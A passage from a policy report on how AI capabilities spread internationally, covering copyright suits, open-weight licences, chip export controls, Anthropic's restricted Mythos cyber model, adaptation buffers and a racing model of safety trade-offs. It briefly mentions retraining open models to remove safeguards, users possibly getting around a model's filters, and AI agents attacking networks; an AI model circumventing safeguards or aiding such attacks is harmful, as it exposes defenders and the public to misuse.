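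Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for companies such as OpenAI. Madigan (2026) sides with copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance (2026) criticises the court for doing "a disservice to fair use" in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. The decision applies less broadly because ROSS's system only retrieved passages from court opinions and generated no new text. A general chatbot also competes less directly with most of the books it was trained on, though one that answers questions about today's news may well compete with a newspaper.

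That issue is before a New York court in The New York Times's 2023 case against OpenAI. The court had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The American government supports OpenAI's view. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. American law sets minimum statutory damages at $750 for each infringed work, so if all of them qualified separately, OpenAI would owe at least $8.1 billion.

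### Does copyright delay AI?

So far, copyright law seems to have had little effect on which countries lead. Japan and Singapore have some of the most permissive rules, but neither has a developer close to the frontier. The United States and China have such developers, even though they face more legal uncertainty there. Computing power and skilled researchers evidently matter more, but the comparison can't show how Japanese or Singaporean developers would have done under stricter rules.

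Companies can also choose where to train. Copyright applies country by country, so a developer may be able to copy works for training where the law is lenient and sell the finished model elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images dropped part of its English case against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained its image generator in Britain.

A model's outputs are harder to move abroad than its training. *World Map Copyright Cases* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) records a 2025 German ruling that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics in reproducible form. Another German court allowed a nonprofit to compile an image data set under the exception for text and data mining. A developer could therefore train lawfully and still face a claim when its chatbot reproduces lyrics for a user in Germany. The developer can usually filter such answers without withdrawing the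 service.

Clear cases of copyright delaying a model's launch are hard to find. In 2024 Meta withheld image-capable models from the European Union, but it blamed unpredictable regulation in general, and its main dispute with European authorities was about personal data.

Copyright may have more effect on which companies survive. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about two weeks of its computing spending in the third quarter of 2026, but about 14 times the 2025 revenue of the Chinese developer Zhipu. ROSS shut down in 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, because it could not raise money during the lawsuit. If courts require developers to pay for training data, rich companies can buy licences, while newcomers may have to rely on older works or someone else's model.

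### What an open licence can control

When a company publishes a model's weights, it usually attaches a licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Meta's Llama licences are stricter. They ban certain uses, require very large companies to ask permission, and, for some models, exclude people and companies based in the European Union.

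License conditions on model weights are hard to enforce abroad. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have accepted the contract. The developer also has to discover the misuse, which can happen entirely on a private computer. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company objected, but it could not take the model back.

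Licences give companies some control over large, visible businesses, which employ lawyers and have assets to protect, but little over criminals or foreign armies.

For countries that rely on open models, a bigger risk is that developers stop publishing new ones. Epoch AI notes that Meta promoted open models in 2024 but later moved towards closed ones, and that Alibaba had shown signs of the same shift by April 2026. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. If developers stopped publishing open models, a hospital could keep using the last one it downloaded, but that model would fall further behind the frontier every month.

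### The fight over distillation

American companies have mostly responded to suspected copying by Chinese developers with accusations rather than lawsuits. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. By April 2026, Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, and neither company offers its service in mainland China.

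Copyright gives AI developers a weak basis for suing rivals that train on their chatbots' answers. American law protects only works with a human author, so nobody may own those answers, and the developers' terms give the customer any rights that do exist. A copyright claim would also be awkward for a developer like OpenAI, which maintains that training on newspaper articles without permission is fair use. OpenAI could reply that its customers agree to a contract and a newspaper's readers may not have, but its argument would then depend on the contract rather than on copyright.

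Trade secret claims are difficult too, because the developer willingly sends the answers to customers. A breach of contract claim is more promising, but the developer has to show who was behind the accounts and how much harm they caused. If the customer is a Chinese company with no American assets, the developer may need a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment, which happens only occasionally. Even a successful case would probably end years after the disputed model had become obsolete. These obstacles help explain why American developers close suspicious accounts and ask their government for help.

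### Secrecy keeps out testers as well as rivals

The rules that slow competitors can also make it harder for outsiders to find a model's dangerous flaws. Independent researchers can study a hosted model's answers, but they can't examine its weights or be sure the company hasn't changed it since their last test. Some tests may also break the terms of service. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith.

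Open weights remove most of these obstacles. US government testers could evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro without DeepSeek's permission, and anyone who doubts their results can repeat the tests on the same model. Researchers can also retrain an open model to find abilities that its safeguards hid. But criminals can retrain the model too, and rival developers can study it to shorten their own lag.

A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by giving selected testers access to the weights under a confidentiality agreement. Drug companies already show regulators data that they keep from competitors. If the arrangement is voluntary, the developer chooses the testers and may control what they publish, so outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable result.

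The case for secrecy also depends on how far ahead the model is. If it is no better than existing open models, withholding it protects the company's business but does little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Withholding a much stronger model may delay the arrival of equivalent models by several months, but the public benefits only if somebody uses that time to find and fix the problems.

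## Can governments and companies delay the spread of AI, and what does the delay buy?

Governments and companies can deliberately slow the spread of AI, but recent restrictions have probably delayed it by only months. Governments mainly restrict the chips that developers need to train and run models, while companies restrict who may use a finished model. Both kinds of restriction may give people time to prepare for a dangerous ability before it is widely available. How much this helps depends on who gets the time and how fast they can act.

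### How chip controls are meant to work

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused to grant one. The rules identify these chips mainly by a score, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Since late 2023 the controls have covered any AI chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some that score less. Nvidia's H100, long the standard chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Other rules restrict Chinese companies' access to the machines and memory they would need to make comparable chips.

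A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train less ambitious models and serve fewer customers. These effects take time to appear after a ban because chips already in China keep working. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The US government had banned sales of the H800 to China more than a year before the release.

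In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries, including India and Switzerland, were each limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s until 2027, though approved data-centre companies could exceed the limit. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and to keep most of the world's computing power in the United States and allied countries.

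The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class. It then negotiated with governments one at a time, and the United Arab Emirates was reportedly getting hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. American companies defended such sales by arguing that China would supply the chips if they didn't. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, dismissed this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying Chinese companies could not make the same offer.

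Policy on sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. That summer it agreed to allow them again in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. The next month the Commerce Department changed its rules to let officials approve these sales case by case, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned. In December 2026 Congress was considering additional controls, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

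### Smuggled and rented chips

At that hearing, on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had not acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them. The Justice Department is also investigating.

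The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) discusses how many chips have reached China, which the testimony didn't settle. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate of 140,000 is nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a country like India buy over several years. The range is so wide that smuggling could be anything from a minor to a major source of China's computing power.

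Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. American rules have mainly governed where a chip is shipped, so renting time on a machine that stays in Malaysia has generally not counted as an export, and better customs checks would not prevent it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

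The chip controls seem to have hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But China's capability lag has not grown steadily since then. Perhaps the controls achieved little, or perhaps Chinese developers would have caught up without them. We can't observe what would have happened without the controls, so we can't tell how much difference they made.

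### Why a restriction buys limited time

Even a well-enforced control has to work against falling costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship between spending and performance as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, *f*ₕ converts the money into a number of operations, and *f*ₐ converts the operations into the model's performance, *p*. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better training methods improve *f*ₐ. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

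These improvements let more developers afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also give each developer better performance for the same money, which is the performance effect. Suppose a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to reach today and the cost falls to a third each year. A developer with $100 million can reach it after about 2.1 years. By then, a leader that still spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so it keeps its lead even though the dangerous ability has spread.

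Export controls make computing power more expensive for the countries they target. If the cost of an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year and the controls multiply a developer's costs by *m*, the developer has to wait roughly an extra ln *m* / ln *r* years. With *r* at 3, doubling the costs adds about seven and a half months, and quadrupling them adds only 15 months. If costs fell tenfold a year, doubling them would add less than four months. Restrictions therefore cause the shortest delays when AI is progressing fastest, which is probably when people most need the extra time.

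The calculation assumes that the developer's budget stays the same and that money is the only obstacle. Still, it shows how controls could keep a country behind the frontier for years without keeping any particular ability from it for long. Toner uses this difference in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) to argue that export controls can reduce the number of developers able to build the largest computing clusters, but are a poor way to stop terrorists from ever getting a model that can help them attack a power grid, because the computing power such a model needs keeps shrinking.

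Nuclear weapons are different because making one still takes a substantial amount of enriched uranium or plutonium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that even with this bottleneck, controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military force. Toner expects a lasting ban on dangerous AI abilities would require ever more intrusive surveillance as smaller computers became sufficient.

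### A head start for selected organisations

Companies can control access to a model more precisely than governments can through customs checks, at least while they alone have it. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld from the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

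The first group included 12 American technology companies (among them Apple, Microsoft and Amazon) and about 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that spoke to Politico that month, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and called it a significant leap, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute probably got access largely because it has more than 100 technical specialists and a record of testing models before release.

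Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that even the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's banks and power plants, lacked access to the model, although other government agencies were using it.

Governments without access were concerned about both security and fairness. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said that the possible sale of such tools on the open market had serious implications for European security and sovereignty. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access to avoid "competitive distortions". India sought access for its critical infrastructure, though an Indian commentary, *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, argued that depending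 on a closed American product would weaken the country's sovereignty without improving its defences. A representative of a Chinese think tank also asked for access, and Anthropic immediately refused, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list includes no African or Latin American country. By 10 September, five months after the first group got Mythos Preview, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing the successor model,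 Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

The head start was useful to the first partners, who found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity in less than two months. But Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck.

The public got a model of the same class on 9 June: Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with filters that block requests likely to help an attacker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the filters strong enough for a public release. A week earlier, the company had written that it had not yet developed such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. The filters also block some legitimate security work, so a defender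 using Fable 5 gets less help than a Glasswing partner using Mythos 5.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to fears that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms were American organisations. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

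By then, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries had asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws that had prompted the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order interrupted defenders for nearly three weeks without keeping the ability to identify those flaws from attackers.

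### What people can do with the time

Toner uses the term **adaptation buffer** for the time between when a leading model first shows a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to train the operators of power and water systems, pay for new defensive tools and plan how to recover from a large attack. They can also lengthen the buffer by delaying the ability's spread or by predicting the ability earlier so that preparations start sooner.

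*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three points at which such preparations can keep a new AI ability from causing serious damage. Suppose criminals plan to use AI to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. Police can make the attempt riskier by catching and prosecuting such gangs (avoidance). The hospital can install software updates so that the attack fails (defence). It can also keep offline copies of its records and practise working on paper, so that a successful attack harms fewer patients (remedy).

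Only some of this work requires early access to the model. A hospital in Addis Ababa can make backups without access to Mythos. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), described a series of attacks in which AI agents exploited no new weaknesses. The agents found and attacked existing ones faster, more persistently and at low cost. A country excluded from Glasswing could have prevented many such attacks with ordinary maintenance.

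Early access matters more for finding unknown flaws and for deciding what to prepare for. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. Officials who can't test a model may misjudge the risk and spend scarce money on the wrong defences.

Some defences may take longer to build than any realistic buffer would last, which is a serious objection to this approach. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 for restricting dangerous abilities indefinitely, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. The case for buffers is strongest in cybersecurity, where a better model can find flaws before attackers do and a repair can protect every copy of a program. It is weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, and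 making and distributing a vaccine can take longer than releasing a virus. Toner accepts that adaptation might fail, especially if rapid progress creates several new threats at once, but still prefers it to a ban that she expects to be intrusive and ineffective.

### Who is still exposed when the buffer ends?

The value of a delay can be worked out for a particular defender. Suppose a leading company announces a model with a dangerous hacking ability in month 0, and an open-weight model matches it in month *L*. If a defender starts work in month *s* and needs *u* months to finish, it is exposed for

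*s* + *u* − *L*

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The table applies this to three invented defenders. The lags of four and seven months are the range that Britain's AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models on cyber tasks, and 11 months is scaling01's projection of how long Chinese developers would take to match Mythos Preview.

| Defender | Starts in month | Months needed | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag | Exposure with an 11-month lag |
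|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American software company with immediate access | 0 | 3 | None | None | None |
| Ethiopian hospital that waits for its supplier's update | 3 | 6 | 5 months | 2 months | None |
| Tax office with its own software and access from month 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 months | 6 months | 2 months |

Getting access three months earlier helps the tax office exactly as much as delaying the open-weight model by three months, and it doesn't hold back the model's harmless uses for everyone else. But each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could leak or steal the model, so a company can't simply give early access to every tax office in the world.

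The hospital would gain most from installing updates faster. Taking six months may not be unusual. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. These are specialist companies in a rich region. Hospitals in poorer countries often have fewer technical staff and older equipment, and may use software that nobody updates any more.

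Security updates can increase the danger for people who are slow to install them, because attackers can study an update to learn what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic found that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write code exploiting a disclosed flaw in Windows. If other companies' models gain this ability, attackers could use the 10,000 flaws found by Glasswing partners to target anyone who has not installed the fixes.

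Attackers also may not need to wait for an open-weight model. The National Cyber Security Centre mentions illegal resellers of access to hosted models, and a thief could steal a leading model. Defenders in Ethiopia could then have less time to prepare than a comparison of public models would suggest.

### When excluded countries look elsewhere

Restrictions also give other countries a reason to find a supplier that Washington doesn't control. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was unavailable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that nobody could suddenly withdraw. The company's shares rose by more than 30% in a day (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The founder of the South Korean start-up Upstage called for his country to become as self-reliant in AI as possible. The German Marshall Fund sees the episode as a new incentive for Europe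 to develop its own AI, but considers complete independence unachievable.

The order may have caused less of this shift than it seems. Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a platform for accessing different companies' models, in the week the order arrived, but demand for them had already overtaken demand for American ones. Price was one obvious attraction, as DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. South Korea had started its state-backed competition to build national models in 2025. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence, which would leave it dependent on another company subject to the US government.

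Building a competitive model takes far longer than the 19 days for which Fable 5 was unavailable, so the order probably did little to create new developers immediately. But repeated restrictions could sustain public funding for such developers. They would also give hospitals and ministries a reason to adapt their systems to open-weight models, which Washington can't withdraw. Each restriction could therefore leave American officials with fewer foreign users to cut off next time.

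## Does national advantage come from inventing AI or from using it widely?

Chip controls make the most sense if a lead in building AI gives a country a lasting advantage over its rivals. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that such a lead matters less than governments think. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he says the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that used the new technologies most widely, whoever invented them. A government that agrees with him should worry more about whether its own factories, clinics and offices use AI well than about whether its rivals are four or eight months behind the frontier.

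Ding argues against the leading-industry theory, a common explanation of how technology makes countries powerful. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In this theory, a country that dominates a fast-growing new industry earns large profits while its rivals learn to copy it, and it can spend those profits on research and weapons. The advantage comes early and fades as the industry spreads. Governments that hold this view tend to fund elite research and guard its results.

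Ding thinks this is the wrong model for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. No single industry is big enough to lift a whole economy, so the large gains come decades later, when ordinary firms across the economy have reorganised around the technology. That takes many competent engineers, not only a few brilliant ones, and Ding calls the schools and training schemes that produce them "skill infrastructure". He told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that the brilliance of a country's Silicon Valleys matters less than how well they connect to places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

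### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on three periods.

| Industrial revolution | Winner under the leading-industry theory | Winner under Ding's theory | Country that came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Britain, through textiles and steam engines | Britain, through machinery in many industries | Britain |
| Second | Germany, through chemicals | United States, through machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
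| Third | Japan, through consumer electronics | United States, through computers in every sector | United States |

Both theories explain Britain's success, so it can't be used to choose between them. Ding's evidence on Britain is about how it succeeded. Trade associations connected a large class of mechanical and civil engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures to working people.

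Germany is a better test. It had outstanding chemists and dominated the chemical industry, yet the United States became the leading economy. American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries, and their machine tools cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. Similar tools could make guns, sewing machines and bicycles. But the United States also had more people than Germany, a huge internal market and plentiful natural resources, so it might have pulled ahead even with mediocre engineering schools.

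In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics. But American productivity surged in the 1990s, after computers had spread through the rest of the economy, including services. Ding partly credits American universities, which had trained many people in computer science.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply by Ding, includes a debate over how much the Japanese case proves. David Kang points out that Japan had far fewer people than the United States and could hardly have matched its total output. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. These figures can't rest on the same exchange rate, because a country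 with half the population and 85% of the income per person would have only a little over 40% of the output. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding allows, at least for total economic power, but Japan's failure to catch up in productivity is still a problem for the leading-industry theory.

The other reviewers have more practical complaints. Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that no politician plans for a payoff decades away. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance which schools and institutions work, since otherwise a researcher can credit whatever the winning country happened to have. Ding answers that researchers can spot likely general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting the fields whose patents mention them. He concedes that he has not specified the institutions, which took a different form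 in each period.

### Does China have a diffusion deficit?

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that most assessments of China's rise put too much weight on invention, which they measure by patents, scientific papers and research spending. When Ding measured how widely Chinese businesses had adopted digital technology, China did much worse, and he called the difference a diffusion deficit. His evidence, described in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), includes slow adoption of digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. He compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which also invented more than it managed to spread.

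The evidence on robots now points the other way. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700. China had five times as many in total and about a quarter more per person.

Estimates of AI use disagree on whether China or the United States is ahead. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones used generative AI. It also cites a March 2025 survey with nearly equal figures, 56% for Greater China and 57% for North America. Microsoft's estimates put the United States well ahead. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, also puts China behind, but it compares a share of all Chinese people with a share of working-age Americans.

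The United States and China may be strong in different sectors. A RAND study of AI developers, summarised in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), found that American firms cluster in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese firms in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy. The study counts companies that make AI products, so it doesn't show how much anyone uses them. CSIS still puts the United States clearly ahead in cloud computing, which makes it easier to roll out new software.

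In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects Ding's deficit thesis for the past two decades. He credits China with using one technology after another to move into more valuable kinds of manufacturing. By October 2026 some experts were correcting the opposite impression, that China is far ahead in adoption. The economist Martin Chorzempa discusses why its lead may be smaller than many people assume in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026). Ding's thesis looks out of date for factories, but the deficit may well persist in ordinary firms' use of software and cloud services.

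### If AI speeds up its own development

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers quickly and might drive its own spread. AI could also do the research that produces better AI, in which case a short lead in invention might be worth far more than it was with electricity.

Suppose two developers progress at the same pace, one six months behind the other, and each becomes five times as fast once its AI reaches a certain level. In the six months between the leader reaching that level and the follower reaching it, the leader makes progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. The capability lag is still six months, but the gap in ability has grown fivefold.

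Whether that gap is decisive depends on what the leader can do in six months. Breaking into a rival's networks or designing better weapons software doesn't require millions of firms to reorganise. A leader could also keep its best model to itself, which would stop rivals from distilling it. For Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant warning sign of sudden jumps in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

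However, faster research still needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, so the speed-up may be much smaller than fivefold. Followers have also kept learning from leaders' published work and released models. Six months is short compared with the years that medical AI systems often need to reach clinics, so a country could have the best model for half a year and gain little economic power from it before others caught up.

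Self-improving AI might weaken Ding's theory in another way. He thinks adoption depends on a broad base of engineers, but a capable AI agent could do much of their work. Countries with few engineers would then be at less of a disadvantage, and electricity, computing power and regulators' approval would matter more. Widespread use would still make a country richer, but it would give less advantage over rivals who could rent the same AI agents.

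Ding's history is therefore a better guide to economic growth over decades than to a military or cyber contest over months. If the gains from AI take decades, a country loses almost nothing by testing a model for two more months before release, but its government may see that delay as a danger if a few months could be decisive.

### Governments in a hurry

China has made wide use of AI a national goal. In August 2025, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) set out the "AI Plus" initiative for local governments and ministries. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the plan covers science, industry, consumption, well-being, governance and global cooperation. Its targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Sheehan asked several people whether these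 percentages apply to the six areas or to the whole economy, and got different answers.

Sheehan thinks the plan's numbers matter less than the signal it sends. Local officials who promote a favoured technology can expect faster promotion, and private investors usually follow them. After an earlier AI plan in 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund. But private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many local governments are now struggling to pay their bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also expects scarce venture capital to hold the plan back. Sheehan leans towards thinking the plan will not speed up adoption much, although China might still overtake the United States for other reasons.

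The plan could make officials less cautious even without new money. Sheehan calls this "policy as permission", meaning officials have less reason to fear punishment if an AI experiment fails. That helps hospitals try something useful, but it also protects those that skip proper trials. The plan does tell officials to assess the risk to jobs. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, warns that a faster spread of AI could bring such risks sooner. He notes that Chinese companies had to switch off some AI functions during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating. A government can do that to a chatbot without much disruption, but not to a system that hospitals rely on for every admission.

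The United States wants other countries to use American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of chips, data-centre services, models, security measures and applications, with government help in financing them. The programme is partly meant to compete with cheap Chinese models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that American companies could lose users worldwide, and with them the power to set technical standards. It adds that chip controls do little to stop China from gathering valuable data in its factories. Export packages could spread good security along with the models, but competition from a cheaper rival gives sellers a reason to ask fewer questions about how buyers will use the technology.

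Like Ding, OpenAI (2026) argues that the biggest economic gains come from turning new capabilities into everyday use, not from invention alone. *Ending the Capability Overhang* describes the company's OpenAI for Countries programme, which offers governments help with education, health, skills training, cybersecurity and disaster relief. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the programme, warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) that countries that use AI less may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. OpenAI profits when governments act on this warning. Evidence from past technologies partly supports it. Countries that made little use of one technology mostly made little use of the next, though a few, such as South Korea, caught up.

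The World Bank, which does not sell AI, also advises speed. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in August, in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, that the bank had urged low-income economies to seize a "golden opportunity". For a country like Ethiopia, the case for hurrying is strongest for electricity, internet connections, digital records and training, which take years to put in place and will be useful whichever AI model succeeds. The case is weaker for putting AI in charge of diagnoses. The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling fast, so a health ministry that spends another year on trials will probably get a better system for less money.

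## Does a narrow lead make countries take more risk?

Governments that feel rushed may skip precautions, and they probably feel most rushed when a rival is close behind. No AI race between countries has ended yet, so researchers have studied the danger mainly with mathematical models. In most of these models, a narrow lead makes developers take more risk, but the effect depends on how badly each side wants to beat the other and on what they know about each other.

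### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

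Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, so that is what the gamble is worth. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to gamble as long as

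*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, and anything higher would tempt the follower to overtake it.

With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60%. If the teams are exactly level, they abandon precautions altogether, even though both would be better off if both kept them.

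### What rivals know about each other

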